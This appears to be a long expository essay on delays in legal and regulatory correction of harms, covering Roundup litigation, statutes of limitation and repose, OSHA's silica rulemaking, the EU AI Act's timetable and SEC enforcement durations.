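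John Durnell sued in 2019 over a cancer he attributed to two decades of exposure to Roundup. A Missouri court awarded him $1.25 million and a state appeals court upheld the award, according to News From The States. On 25 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled against him 7–2. It held that when the EPA has approved a pesticide label without a cancer warning, federal pesticide law bars claims that the company should have included one (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Most Roundup plaintiffs had relied on such claims. Justice Jackson objected in dissent that the ruling left Durnell without a remedy.

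On 20 November 2026 a Missouri judge approved a national settlement in which Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as many as 21 years. Average payments range from $10,000 to $165,000, depending on exposure, age and the severity of the illness. The deal also covers people exposed before February 2026 who fall ill later, an arrangement close to one the Supreme Court refused to allow for asbestos in 1997. The judge thought rejecting the deal might have pushed Bayer into bankruptcy. Gerson Smoger, a lawyer who opposed it, complained that it denies future patients any chance of punitive damages while glyphosate stays on the market. Objectors could still appeal.

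Bayer had already removed glyphosate from the new versions of Roundup it sells to American households, where many of the claims came from. If glyphosate causes lymphoma, this change has probably prevented more illness than the settlement will, and Bayer made it without waiting for the Supreme Court or a final deal. The correction would be incomplete, though, because farmers still use glyphosate. If glyphosate is harmless, there was no correction lag, and Bayer has paid billions of dollars over an injury it didn't cause.

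### Strategy or screening

Critics blame the delay on defendant companies, which gain from paying late. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company that must pay $1 billion in ten years needs to set aside only $614 million today. Some plaintiffs also die or give up in the meantime. Bayer described its class settlement and its Supreme Court appeal as parts of a "multi-pronged containment strategy", according to High Plains Journal's *High court sides with Monsanto on Roundup cancer warning label*. That does not prove Bayer was stalling, and the Supreme Court agreed with its legal argument.

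Business groups blame weak claims for the delay. The Institute for Legal Reform (2021), part of the US Chamber of Commerce, argues that plaintiffs in MDLs rarely have to produce basic evidence early on, so weak cases pile up alongside strong ones until the defendant settles with everyone or goes bankrupt. Judges can order fact sheets to find out who used the product and became ill, but someone then has to check tens of thousands of them.

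By the late 1990s, more than 90 percent of new asbestos claims were for conditions other than cancer, and most of those claimants seem to have had no current impairment. Courts in Massachusetts, Chicago and Baltimore had started putting unimpaired claimants on inactive lists, which let them file before their deadline expired and then wait until they became ill enough to proceed. This deliberate delay can preserve money for people who are dying, but it also leaves the claimants who wait without payment for medical monitoring, and their lawyers without fees.

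Outside money complicates these cases. Stanford Law School's *Managing MDLs* (2025) warns that aggressive advertising may lead lawyers to take weak claims, and that high-interest loans may encourage law firms to settle too early. An early settlement shortens the litigation but may leave seriously ill clients with too little compensation.

Weak claims can explain why sorting and valuing a mass tort takes years, but not why Raytech spent a decade trying to avoid Raymark's debts. The two sides also don't always want to sort claims early, because a large number of claims gives the plaintiffs' lawyers bargaining power and a single group settlement gives the company certainty. Court dockets record dates but not motives, so they can't show how much of the delay comes from each cause.

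### Complaints written with AI

More people have been suing without a lawyer since AI chatbots became widely available. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases from fiscal years 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33 percent of these cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94 percent afterwards. Their share reached 22.3 percent in the last quarter of the period. The average number of cases they brought rose from 4,152 to 6,423 a quarter, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

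Cohen-Sasson looked for AI's part in this by analysing 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers in two categories, civil rights and a range of other federal statutes. The method flags a complaint if it combines unusually even sentence lengths, a varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. Some complaints had these features before ChatGPT existed, so Cohen-Sasson counted only the increase, which amounts to 13.9 percent of the later complaints that were not written on a court form.

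The flagged complaints cited more law but did no better in court. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged ones and 53.6 percent of the others. Plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints won judgments no more often than the others. Chatbots may make weak claims look stronger, or help people file claims they would otherwise have dropped. The study can't separate these explanations or prove that AI caused the rise in filings. Many recent cases are still open, so the dismissal rates could change.

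Plaintiffs in mass torts usually have lawyers, so suits filed without lawyers mostly take judges' time away from MDLs rather than adding cases to them. The increase is about 9,000 cases a year, roughly a quarter of the number that entered MDLs in fiscal 2025. A judge can deal with thousands of earplug claims in one order, but someone has to read each unrelated complaint separately. Cohen-Sasson expects courts to adopt AI more slowly than litigants do, because of procurement rules, ethical standards and worries about reliability. Chatbots may still help some injured people who would otherwise never have reached a court. The plaintiff was new to the study's sample in 79.4 percent of the flagged cases, compared with 70.2 percent of the others.

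## Filing deadlines and injuries that appear late

Courts enforce deadlines for suing, and some pass before a slow-developing disease causes any symptoms. For such diseases, the event that starts the filing period often matters more than the length of the period.

### One worker under different rules

A statute of limitations is a deadline that runs from the injury or its discovery. Under the discovery rule, the period starts when the injured person knew or should have known of the injury and its cause. Courts may also pause the period (tolling) if the defendant fraudulently concealed facts that the injured person needed. A statute of repose is a deadline that runs from the defendant's act, such as the sale of a product, even if the product has not yet hurt anyone.

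Suppose a worker breathes a toxic dust in year 0, soon after the manufacturer sells it to the worker's employer. The worker falls ill in year 25, learns the cause from a doctor in year 27 and sues the manufacturer that same year. The limitation period in the table is three years.

| Rule | Clock starts | Last year to sue | Suit in year 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limitation from exposure | Year 0 | Year 3 | Too late |
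| Limitation from illness | Year 25 | Year 28 | In time |
| Limitation with the discovery rule | Year 27 | Year 30 | In time |
| Limitation from exposure, tolled for concealment until year 27 | Year 27 | Year 30 | In time |
| Ten-year repose | Year 0 | Year 10 | Too late |
| 25-year repose | Year 0 | Year 25 | Too late |

The discovery rule is the most reliable help to this worker, but its deadline also depends on when the worker "should have known". If a judge decides that a sensible person would have asked about the dust in year 25, the deadline moves earlier, to year 28. Tolling helps only if the worker can prove that the manufacturer hid something, so it doesn't help if nobody knew the dust was dangerous.

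A statute of repose can defeat the claim even where the discovery rule applies, because the worker has to meet both deadlines. Courts generally don't toll repose periods for concealment unless the legislature has made an exception.

A short repose period can also protect a manufacturer that keeps selling. If the disease always takes 25 years to appear and the ten-year period runs separately for each sale, every claim expires 15 years before the worker falls ill. The manufacturer could sell the dust indefinitely without facing a timely suit. In Shavell's model of how much care firms take, the chance that victims sue would then be zero, and lawsuits would not shorten the correction lag.

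### Silicosis on the railroad

Tom Urie worked for about 30 years as a fireman on steam locomotives, which dropped sand on the rails for grip. The sand was 80 to 90 percent silica, and the dust blew into the cab. In May 1940 Urie became too ill to work, and within weeks doctors diagnosed silicosis, a lung disease caused by silica dust. He sued the railroad's trustee in November 1941 under a federal law with a three-year limitation period.

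The railroad argued that Urie had sued too late because he had been breathing the dust since about 1910 and must have contracted the disease well before November 1938. Another possible argument was that every breath was a separate injury, which would have limited his claim to roughly the last 18 months of his employment. Under that argument, a man who had moved to a dust-free job more than three years before his diagnosis would have recovered nothing.

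In *Urie v. Thompson* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected both arguments. The justices thought Congress could not have meant to punish "blameless ignorance", or to expect a worker to diagnose a disease that had no symptoms yet. They treated Urie as injured only when the accumulated effects of the dust appeared. Because he was diagnosed so soon after he stopped work, they didn't have to consider a worker who is ill for two years before learning why.

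The decision interpreted federal law, which left states free to set deadlines for claims under their own laws.

### Contaminated water in North Carolina

CTS Corporation made electronics on a site in North Carolina from 1959 to 1985 and sold the property in 1987. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Decides CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* recounts that owners of the site and of neighbouring land sued in 2011. They said they had first learned from the EPA in 2009 that their groundwater was contaminated. But North Carolina had a ten-year statute of repose, which ran from the defendant's last act. The deadline, counted from the sale, had passed in 1997, 12 years before the owners said they learned of the contamination.

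The owners relied on a federal law about hazardous waste. Arnold & Porter's *U.S. Supreme Court Holds that CERCLA Does Not Preempt State Statutes* (2014) explains that the law overrides state limitation periods that start too early and applies the discovery rule to injuries from released chemicals. An appeals court agreed with the owners that the law should also override repose periods, because Congress had wanted to help people harmed by pollution. The Supreme Court reversed 7–2 in June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger*, and held that the law changes only statutes of limitations.

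The ruling left the legislature free to change the deadline. Barclay (2015) notes that North Carolina has since exempted groundwater contamination suits from its repose law.

### Deadlines for the regulator

Federal agencies normally have five years to seek a civil penalty. In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the SEC asked for the same discovery rule that courts apply to defrauded investors. It alleged that a fund adviser had let one client trade rapidly in and out of a fund in return for an investment elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Rejects SEC's Ability to Seek Civil Penalties* dates the alleged violations from 1999 to August 2002 and the complaint to April 2008, about eight months too late for even the last violation.

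The Supreme Court unanimously refused. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on securities fraud statute of limitations* (2013) quotes Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning that ordinary people don't spend their days looking for evidence that someone has cheated them. The SEC exists to look for fraud, and it can demand trading records and subpoena witnesses before it sues. The weakness of this argument is that the SEC may lack the staff to use these powers on every firm. If it doesn't find a violation within five years, the limitation period has the same effect as a statute of repose. JD Supra's *Supreme Court Rules SEC Has Five Years* points out that the Court left open whether the clock stops when a defendant takes further steps to hide the fraud.

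Four years later, in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017), the Court held that disgorgement, the surrender of profits made by breaking the law, was a penalty and therefore also subject to the five-year limit. The SEC had sued Charles Kokesh in 2009 for misappropriating money, starting in 1995, from four companies he advised. A court ordered him to pay a $2.4 million penalty and give up $34.9 million in disgorgement. According to Haynes Boone's *SEC Disgorgement Is Subject to Five Year Statute of Limitations*, $29.9 million of the disgorgement came from conduct outside the five-year period. The ruling therefore prevented the SEC from collecting 86 percent of it.

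In *Public Enforcement After Kokesh*, Velikonja (2019) examined 8,197 SEC enforcement cases filed between fiscal years 2010 and 2018 to find out how many cases the ruling could affect. In 37 percent of them, the charges included conduct more than five years old. That share rose from under 30 percent in 2010 to almost 50 percent in 2018. Insider trading cases usually fell within the five-year limit, while foreign bribery cases almost never did. The SEC estimated that *Kokesh* had cost it $1.1 billion in two years, but Velikonja considers this too high because the agency often waives payments that defendants can't afford.

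Large companies gain less from the limit than these figures suggest, because most settle and the SEC can ask them to sign agreements that suspend the limit during an investigation. The limit mainly benefits individuals who run long frauds on small investors. Velikonja doubts that it encourages many people to start a fraud, because nobody can count on going undetected for five years. But someone who has already gone undetected that long has more reason to continue, since with each further year the SEC can no longer recover another year of old profits.

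Congress partly reversed *Kokesh* on 1 January 2021, in the annual defence bill. The SEC now has ten years to seek disgorgement for violations that involve knowledge of wrongdoing, and ten years to seek injunctions and industry bans, according to National Law Review's *Congress Passes NDAA Legislation Extending SEC’s Disgorgement Powers* (2021). Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *Congress Buries Expanded SEC Disgorgement in End-of-Year Defense Budget* (2021) reports that the change also applied to cases already in progress. The limit for fines is still five years. A ten-year limit would have let the SEC seek more of Kokesh's profits, but not those from before 1999.

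### The European Union's longer period for slow injuries

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies a discovery rule and a repose period to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has three years to sue, starting when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market. If a latent injury made it impossible to sue within ten years, the limit is 25 years.

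The European Union limits liability because it considers unlimited liability unreasonable when products age and safety standards rise. It extends the limit to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear because it thinks ten years would restrict compensation too much. The worker in the table would still lose, because the illness began just as the 25 years ended and the worker learned the cause two years later. Many people with asbestos cancers, which usually take 20 to 40 years to appear, would also lose. They might still have a negligence claim under national law, which the directive leaves in place.

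Unless national law provides otherwise, even a claim filed within 25 years fails if the manufacturer proves that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That may well be true of a new chemical whose harm takes many years to appear.

The directive also treats software as a product. Manufacturers remain liable for defects that arise after the sale from updates or machine learning under their control. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. A recent update could therefore cause harm in a program's eleventh year, and the injured person would be too late to claim unless one of the program's changes counted as substantial.

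### Arguments for and against deadlines

The usual argument for filing deadlines starts with the loss of evidence. Witnesses die, companies discard files, and after 40 years a court may struggle to establish which firm supplied the dust that caused an injury. Deadlines also encourage people to sue promptly. Justia's *CTS Corp. v. Waldburger* (2014) distinguishes this purpose from that of statutes of repose, which reflect a legislature's judgement that a defendant should eventually be free of liability. According to vLex's *Supreme Court*, the Court in *Gabelli* quoted an old remark that even wrongdoers "are entitled to assume that their sins may be forgotten".

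Lost evidence is a weaker reason for filing deadlines in latent disease cases than it seems. Although it gets harder over time to show who was exposed, evidence of what the exposure does usually improves. An insulation worker who sued over lung cancer in 1950 would have had little to show a jury, while one who sued in 1970 could cite Selikoff's study. Lost records also hurt claimants at least as much as defendants, because claimants have to prove their case. Alexis Pluis expected nothing from Purdue for that reason. Nor does it make sense to use deadlines to encourage prompt suits from people who aren't ill yet.

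The appeal to settled expectations has some force for a company that didn't know its product was harmful, but much less for one whose own scientists had warned it. A repose period without an exception for concealment rewards a company for keeping such warnings secret until the period ends.

Insurance is the best argument for repose. An insurer that sold a policy in 1960 could not know what scientists would discover by 2000, how many people would sue or what juries would award them. Even the planners of the Johns-Manville trust, who already knew that asbestos killed, badly underestimated its claims. If nobody can price a risk, firms may operate without cover or stop making useful products. But repose shifts the cost of the illness to the patient, the patient's family and whoever pays for medical care, who are usually less able than the manufacturer to prevent the harm.

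### Small aircraft and the 18-year limit

American manufacturers of small aircraft faced an extreme version of the insurance problem. Planes last for decades, so Cessna, Beech and Piper could be sued over almost anything they had built since the late 1920s or early 1930s. The industry's output fell from more than 14,000 single-engine planes in 1978 to 555 in 1993, according to Reed Smith (2001), and the industry's supporters blamed lawsuits. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which set an 18-year statute of repose for planes with fewer than 20 seats. AVweb's *GARA* lists the exceptions, including those for manufacturers that knowingly concealed information from the aviation regulator and for injured people who were not aboard.

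The 1994 law immediately ended manufacturers' liability for about 65 percent of the small aircraft in use. Helland and Tabarrok (2008) cite official figures showing that suits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001. Some of that drop probably had other causes, because the comparison starts more than a decade before the law and far fewer new planes entered service in between. Production recovered after 1994, and Cessna resumed making small planes.

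*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) measured the effect on safety by comparing accidents among aircraft over 18 years old with accidents among younger aircraft. A manufacturer can't redesign a plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change at that age should come from owners and pilots. Losing the right to sue reduced the probability of an accident by about 13.6 percent, according to Tabarrok's 2013 Marginal Revolution post, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard*. Much of the gain came from less flying, as owners retired some old planes and flew others less, especially at night. Pilots also wore seat belts and filed flight plans more often.

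This result is good evidence that deadlines need not make people less safe, but it doesn't carry over to toxic dust, because a factory worker can't control the air the way a pilot can decide not to fly at night. The study also deliberately held the manufacturers' care constant, so it can't show whether they build new planes less carefully now that liability ends after 18 years. Any effect on their care may be small, because at 5 percent interest a dollar of damages due in 18 years costs a manufacturer only 42 cents today.

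Congress's reason for choosing 18 years also fits aircraft better than chemicals. Lawmakers thought that a product in use for that long had demonstrated its safety. That is sensible for a wing, which would probably have shown a serious defect by then. But cancers caused by asbestos usually take longer than 18 years to appear, so their absence by then would not show that asbestos is safe.

### Reopening expired claims

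Legislatures sometimes give people a second chance to sue. North Carolina passed its exemption for groundwater in the same summer as the *Waldburger* decision, but a federal appeals court held that it didn't apply to families who had already sued over contaminated drinking water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base in the state. In August 2022 Congress set aside both the limitation and repose deadlines for people who had spent at least 30 days at the base between 1953 and 1987. It gave them two years to file and lowered the standard of proof, requiring only that a causal link be as likely as not. The Navy received more than 400,000 claims.

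New York's Child Victims Act of 2019 gave people one year, later extended to two, to sue over childhood sexual abuse no matter how long ago it happened. Claimants filed almost 11,000 suits, and six of the state's eight Catholic dioceses went into bankruptcy between 2019 and 2023. Unlike a worker with an undiagnosed disease, these victims had usually known of the abuse from the start but had taken decades to speak about it.

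Both laws brought in far more claims than courts could try quickly, and the number of filings doesn't show how many were valid. The Camp Lejeune law also didn't shorten the lag in correcting the water contamination, which had ended about 35 years before Congress let the victims sue.

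## How long rulemaking takes from hazard to binding rule

A regulator can protect people who will never sue, including workers who have missed a filing deadline or are not yet ill, but it usually has to write a rule first. For workplace hazards in the United States, writing the rule takes nearly eight years on average, not counting any time before the agency announces that it has started.

### Fifty-eight workplace standards

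In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 58 significant standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest, on scaffolds, took 19 years.

| Period | Standards issued | Average months, start to final rule | Average months, proposal to final rule |
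|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 70 | 30 |
| 1990s | 23 | 118 | 50 |
| 2000s | 10 | 91 | 36 |
| All, including one from 2010 | 58 | 93 | 39 |

The GAO timed each OSHA standard from the date the agency published a request for information or an advance notice of a proposal in the Federal Register. If OSHA had published neither, the GAO counted from the topic's first appearance on the agency's published agenda. This is a fair way to time an agency, but people had often known about the hazard for much longer. OSHA's 1986 asbestos standard counts as taking less than three years, although Selikoff had published his study of insulation workers 22 years earlier. The count for benzene starts in 1983, three years after the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's previous attempt to limit it.

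The average also leaves out rules that OSHA had not finished, such as one on silica dust that it had been working on since 1997. It includes two rules that were later overturned. In 1992 an appeals court threw out the 15-month rule, the fastest of the 58, which had set or updated limits for more than 400 air contaminants at once. Congress cancelled the other, on injuries from repetitive or awkward work.

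### What each step adds

In notice-and-comment rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft rule, takes comments and issues a final rule that opponents can challenge in court. OSHA took an average of 93 months to issue a rule, and 54 of those months passed before it published the draft.

Before issuing a standard, OSHA has to show that current conditions pose a "significant risk" to workers, a requirement the Supreme Court set in the 1980 benzene case. It must also show that each affected industry has the technology to comply and can afford it. Its staff need to spend full days at worksites observing the work and sampling the air, which they can usually do only where the employer agrees to let them in. A survey of employers takes at least a year to design and get approved by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If the rule would significantly affect many small businesses, OSHA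 has to consult a panel of their representatives, which adds about eight months. The OMB then reviews the draft rule.

After OSHA publishes a proposed rule, it takes written comments and usually holds public hearings, where an administrative law judge presides and may let opponents cross-examine witnesses. OSHA then revises the rule and sends it back to the OMB. Opponents have 60 days after the final rule to challenge it in court, where OSHA needs "substantial evidence" for its decision. Most agencies only have to show that they did not act arbitrarily. The stricter test also lengthens the early stages, because staff collect more evidence in case of a lawsuit.

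Some of the time it takes to issue a standard is spent waiting. OSHA typically assigns five staff members to a new standard, but in the late 1990s it put nearly 50 on the rule about repetitive work, and work on other standards stalled. The agency's priorities also tend to change with its head. Heads serve for about three years, and an average standard takes longer than two of their terms to develop.

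Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 standards, and those nine took an average of 55 months. The other 49 must have averaged about 100. The deadlines probably don't account for the whole difference, because Congress also excused OSHA from some procedures in at least three of the nine cases. In one of these cases, Congress gave OSHA six months to revise its rules on needle injuries, but OSHA had already been working on them. Officials at the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) told the GAO that deadlines can also lower the priority of other hazards.

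### Silica, 1974 to 2026

The dust that disabled the railroad fireman Tom Urie was a documented hazard by the early twentieth century. In 1929 the US Public Health Service studied granite cutters in Vermont and recommended a dust limit that employers could meet with affordable ventilation. The agency had not found that this limit prevented silicosis. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Respirable Crystalline Silica in the Workplace* (2018), an association of industrial hygienists still based its own limits on the recommendation, the government applied those limits to federal contractors, and OSHA extended them to other employers in 1971.

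In 1974 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms of silica per cubic metre of air. OSHA's limits for quartz, a common form of silica, were equivalent to about 100 in general industry and 250 in construction. OSHA asked for comments on the recommendation that year but did not adopt it. In 1992 it proposed lowering the construction limit to 100, but the proposal ended when the appeals court struck down the rule on air contaminants.

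Silica returned to OSHA's agenda in 1997, and a small-business panel reviewed a draft in 2003. According to *Rulemaking history and timeline*, OSHA sent its proposal to the OMB on 14 February 2011 for a review that was supposed to take at most 120 days but took 30 months. OSHA published the proposal in September 2013, extended the comment period twice and held 14 days of hearings. It issued the final rule in March 2016, setting the limit NIOSH had recommended more than 41 years earlier. Only two and a half of those 41 years fell between the proposal and the final rule, which is less than OSHA's average for that stage.

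Construction firms had to comply with the rule from September 2017 and most other employers from June 2018. An appeals court upheld it in December 2017. Companies that use sand to fracture rock for oil and gas had until June 2021 to install dust controls.

OSHA projected that the rule would prevent 642 deaths a year at a cost of about $1 billion. If that is right, and if the 26 extra months of White House review delayed the rule by the same amount, the delay led to about 1,400 deaths. Construction trade groups put the annual cost at $4.9 billion. The chemical industry pointed out that silicosis deaths had fallen by nearly 90 percent between 1968 and 2010 under the old limits. Government health statisticians attributed much of that fall to a shrinking workforce in heavy industry and to the deaths of people who had breathed the dust before 1971. OSHA's projection also includes deaths from lung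 cancer and kidney disease, which are not counted as silicosis deaths.

The 2016 rule did not cover miners. MSHA adopted the same limit for them in April 2024, but a federal appeals court suspended the compliance deadlines and MSHA put off enforcement. The OMB had a revised rule in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mine Safety Agency Sends Revised Silica Rule to White House* (2026), and Northey and Bogardus (2026), in *White House completes review of black lung dust rule*, reported in August that the review was finished. MSHA proposed the revision on 10 November 2026. It keeps the limit of 50 but changes the monitoring, medical and respirator requirements, as Occupational Health & Safety's *MSHA Proposes Changes to 2024 Silica Dust Rule for Mines* (2026) reports. Jordan Barab, a workplace safety writer who opposes the revision, says it adds a 21 percent margin for measurement error,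 so a mine could reach about 60 before breaking the rule. Only samples taken by MSHA inspectors could lead to a citation, and Barab (2026), in *MSHA Silica Proposal*, notes that inspectors generally visit a mine two to four times a year.

Workers who cut engineered stone for kitchen countertops have been developing silicosis despite OSHA's 2016 silica rule. OSHA began a special enforcement drive in September 2023, and California adopted a temporary standard that December and made it permanent in February 2025. By September 2026, California was proposing an emergency ban on cutting any engineered stone that contains more than 1 percent silica, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Cal/OSHA Moves Toward Emergency Silica Restrictions for Engineered Stone* (2026). The proposal suggests that the state's dust rules had not protected these workers well enough.

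### The dispute over "ossification"

Silica is a standard example for people who think American rulemaking has become slow and difficult, a problem lawyers call ossification. In 1992 the law professor Thomas McGarity made the best-known version of the argument, that Congress, presidents and the courts had added so many analyses and reviews that agencies wrote fewer rules, took longer to write them and turned to less formal ways of making policy.

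*Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee 2010) tests the idea that procedural requirements hinder rulemaking, using data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. The paper reports that its results "largely disconfirm" this idea. Agencies issued many rules and did so relatively quickly. Procedural requirements even seemed to speed rules up, although this effect might weaken or reverse for proposals that had been pending for a long time.

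Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Jotwell, a site where law professors review scholarship, describes a 1992 analysis of 150 EPA rules that found almost no relationship between OMB review and how long the rules took. A study of 71 cases in which courts sent rules back to agencies found that judicial review had not seriously obstructed the agencies.

*Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, the GW Regulatory Studies Center's reply to the Yackees' later work, argues that specialists on individual agencies overwhelmingly regard ossification as a serious problem. These specialists know the agencies well, but they may pay most attention to the rules that stall.

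Both sides can be right about the speed of rulemaking because they measure different things. The GAO timed significant standards at one agency from their first announcement. The Yackees' model covers proposed rules at all agencies, including many routine ones, and leaves out the years before a proposal. Suppose the government finishes 95 routine rules in one year each and five rules on serious hazards in eight years each. The average is 1.35 years, but anyone exposed to one of those five hazards waits eight. Neither study counts hazards for which an agency never started a rule.

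The GAO's figures don't show that procedure causes the delay. OSHA's standards took less time in the 2000s than in the 1990s, even though Congress added new procedural requirements in 1996 and 2000. But OSHA issued only ten standards in the 2000s, down from 23 in the 1990s, so the new requirements may have reduced the number of rules instead of slowing each one. A change in political priorities could also have reduced the number.

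Some procedure may be worth keeping even if it slows rules down. One expert told the GAO that public comment improves standards and clarifies the reasons for them. It also lets opponents show that a supposed hazard isn't real before a rule becomes binding. But it is hard to see how workers benefited from a silica review that ran more than two years past its time limit.

### Emergency rules

OSHA can skip the usual procedure if workers face "grave danger" and an emergency standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard takes effect at once, but OSHA has to replace it within six months with a permanent one, which normally takes several years to produce.

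OSHA issued nine emergency standards between 1971 and 1983, and courts blocked or struck down five of them, at least in part. One of the five, issued in 1983, lowered the exposure limit for asbestos. OSHA estimated that six months under the lower limit would prevent at least 80 eventual deaths. The Fifth Circuit found this estimate too uncertain to prove a grave danger over six months, and thought OSHA could achieve much the same by enforcing the existing limit.

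That reasoning makes the power hard to use against diseases with long latency periods, and it works best against hazards that injure people quickly. Nobody can observe within six months a death that comes 30 years later, so the only evidence available is a projection.

OSHA did not issue another emergency standard until 2021, when it issued two over COVID-19. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked the broader one, which would have required large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. OSHA had received many requests for emergency standards in the decades before 2021. One in 2006 concerned diacetyl, a butter flavouring that had destroyed the lungs of workers in microwave popcorn factories. Officials thought they could have proved grave danger. But manufacturers had quickly improved ventilation and used less of the chemical, which made it harder to argue that an emergency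 rule was necessary, and OSHA decided against one partly for that reason.

Under a similar law, MSHA has had less trouble than OSHA issuing emergency standards. It issued five between 1987 and 2012, and nobody challenged them in court. MSHA regulates a single industry, inspects every mine at least twice a year and faces a more lenient test in court, so its experience may not apply to OSHA.

Without an emergency standard, OSHA can still cite an employer for violating the general duty to keep workplaces free of recognized hazards. It did this after a crowd of about 2,000 shoppers trampled a Walmart worker to death in 2008. But the agency has to prove that the industry recognized the hazard, which is difficult when a danger is new.

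### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act shows how long a new law can take even when legislators start early. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it 38 months later, in June 2024. The Act is a statute, not an agency rule, but it went through comparable stages and took almost the same time as OSHA's average of 39 months from proposal to final rule. ChatGPT came out midway through this period, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose AI models during the negotiations.

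The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. Its strictest general requirements cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in regulated products. Most of these requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. That regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

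| Duty | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Most transparency duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems, classed by their use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
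| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk duties will therefore begin between six and a half and a little over seven years after the Commission's proposal, if the EU doesn't postpone them again. The EU says it delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Without standards, companies would have had to guess how to comply, so keeping the original date could have raised costs without making the systems much safer.

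The EU can also add a duty quickly. The same amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, the ban applies from 2 December 2026, just over four months after the amendment took effect. A ban on a narrow, widely condemned use needs far less technical preparation than requirements for hiring software.

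If a company has put a model of a high-risk system on the market before the deadline, it can generally keep selling that model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. A company that updates its software often may lose this exemption quickly.

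## How long securities and consumer regulators take to act

Once a rule is in force, a regulator still has to find out who is breaking it and build a case. Accounting fraud is useful for measuring how long that takes because it has been illegal in the United States since the 1930s, so none of the delay comes from rulemaking, and because the SEC states in its charges when each violation began and ended. On average, the first charge comes about five and a half years after the first false accounts, usually long after the false reporting has stopped.

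### From the first false accounts to the last charge

In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) followed 585 federal enforcement actions that began between 1978 and 2002. Most started with a trigger event, the first public news that leads to an enforcement action. SEC staff then ask the company for information and may open a formal investigation, which lets them issue subpoenas. Before suing, they send a Wells notice, which gives the target a last chance to argue against charges. The SEC then files charges or drops the case, and it doesn't report dropped cases. This enforcement period lasted more than 50 months on average.

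The SEC's filings identified the trigger event in 371 of the cases. In 194 of these, the company disclosed an accounting irregularity. Others began when a company corrected its past accounts, lost its auditor or delayed a filing. Routine SEC reviews started some cases, but the first news more often came from the company.

In *The Monetary Benefit of Cooperation in Regulatory Enforcement Actions for Financial Misrepresentation*, Files, Martin and Rasmussen (2012) measured how long each stage took in 1,059 enforcement actions from 1978 to 2011.

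| Stage | Average months | Median months |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the violation | 35.6 | 25.1 |
| End of violation to trigger event | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| End of violation to investors' class action | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| End of violation to announcement of formal investigation | 8.3 | 7.0 |
| End of violation to Wells notice | 28.0 | 26.3 |
| End of violation to first charge | 30.4 | 29.7 |
| First charge to last charge | 24.8 | 11.3 |

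Only 54 percent of the companies announced a formal investigation and 13 percent a Wells notice, so the rows cover different sets of companies, and subtracting one from another gives only a rough interval. Most of the wait for a charge still clearly falls in the investigation, which lasted nearly two years after the company announced it.

Files and colleagues put the length of the enforcement process at 4.6 years. That figure matches the time from the end of the violation to the last charge, so it seems to exclude the period of the violation. With that period included, the average is 90.7 months, or about seven and a half years.

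If correction means that the false reporting stops and investors learn of it, correction takes about three years on average. The SEC's first charge comes more than two years later, when the fraud is already over. Fear of the SEC may still have pushed some companies to confess, but these data can't show how many. The delay also costs the SEC money, because the first charge in an average case comes 66 months after the violation began, and by then the five-year limit on fines has passed for the earliest months.

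The SEC measures how long enforcement takes from the date staff open a case. According to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Failing in RIA Enforcement Duties* (2019), the agency took an average of 25 months to bring an action in fiscal 2018, against a target of 20. It filed 49 percent of its first actions within two years, against a target of 65 percent. The average fell to 24 months in fiscal 2019, but Sidley's *The 2019 SEC Enforcement Division Report Behind the Numbers* (2019) notes that emergency cases lowered the average. In these cases, such as ongoing Ponzi schemes, the SEC asks a court for an immediate restraining order. SEC investigations of public companies took more than 36 months on average.

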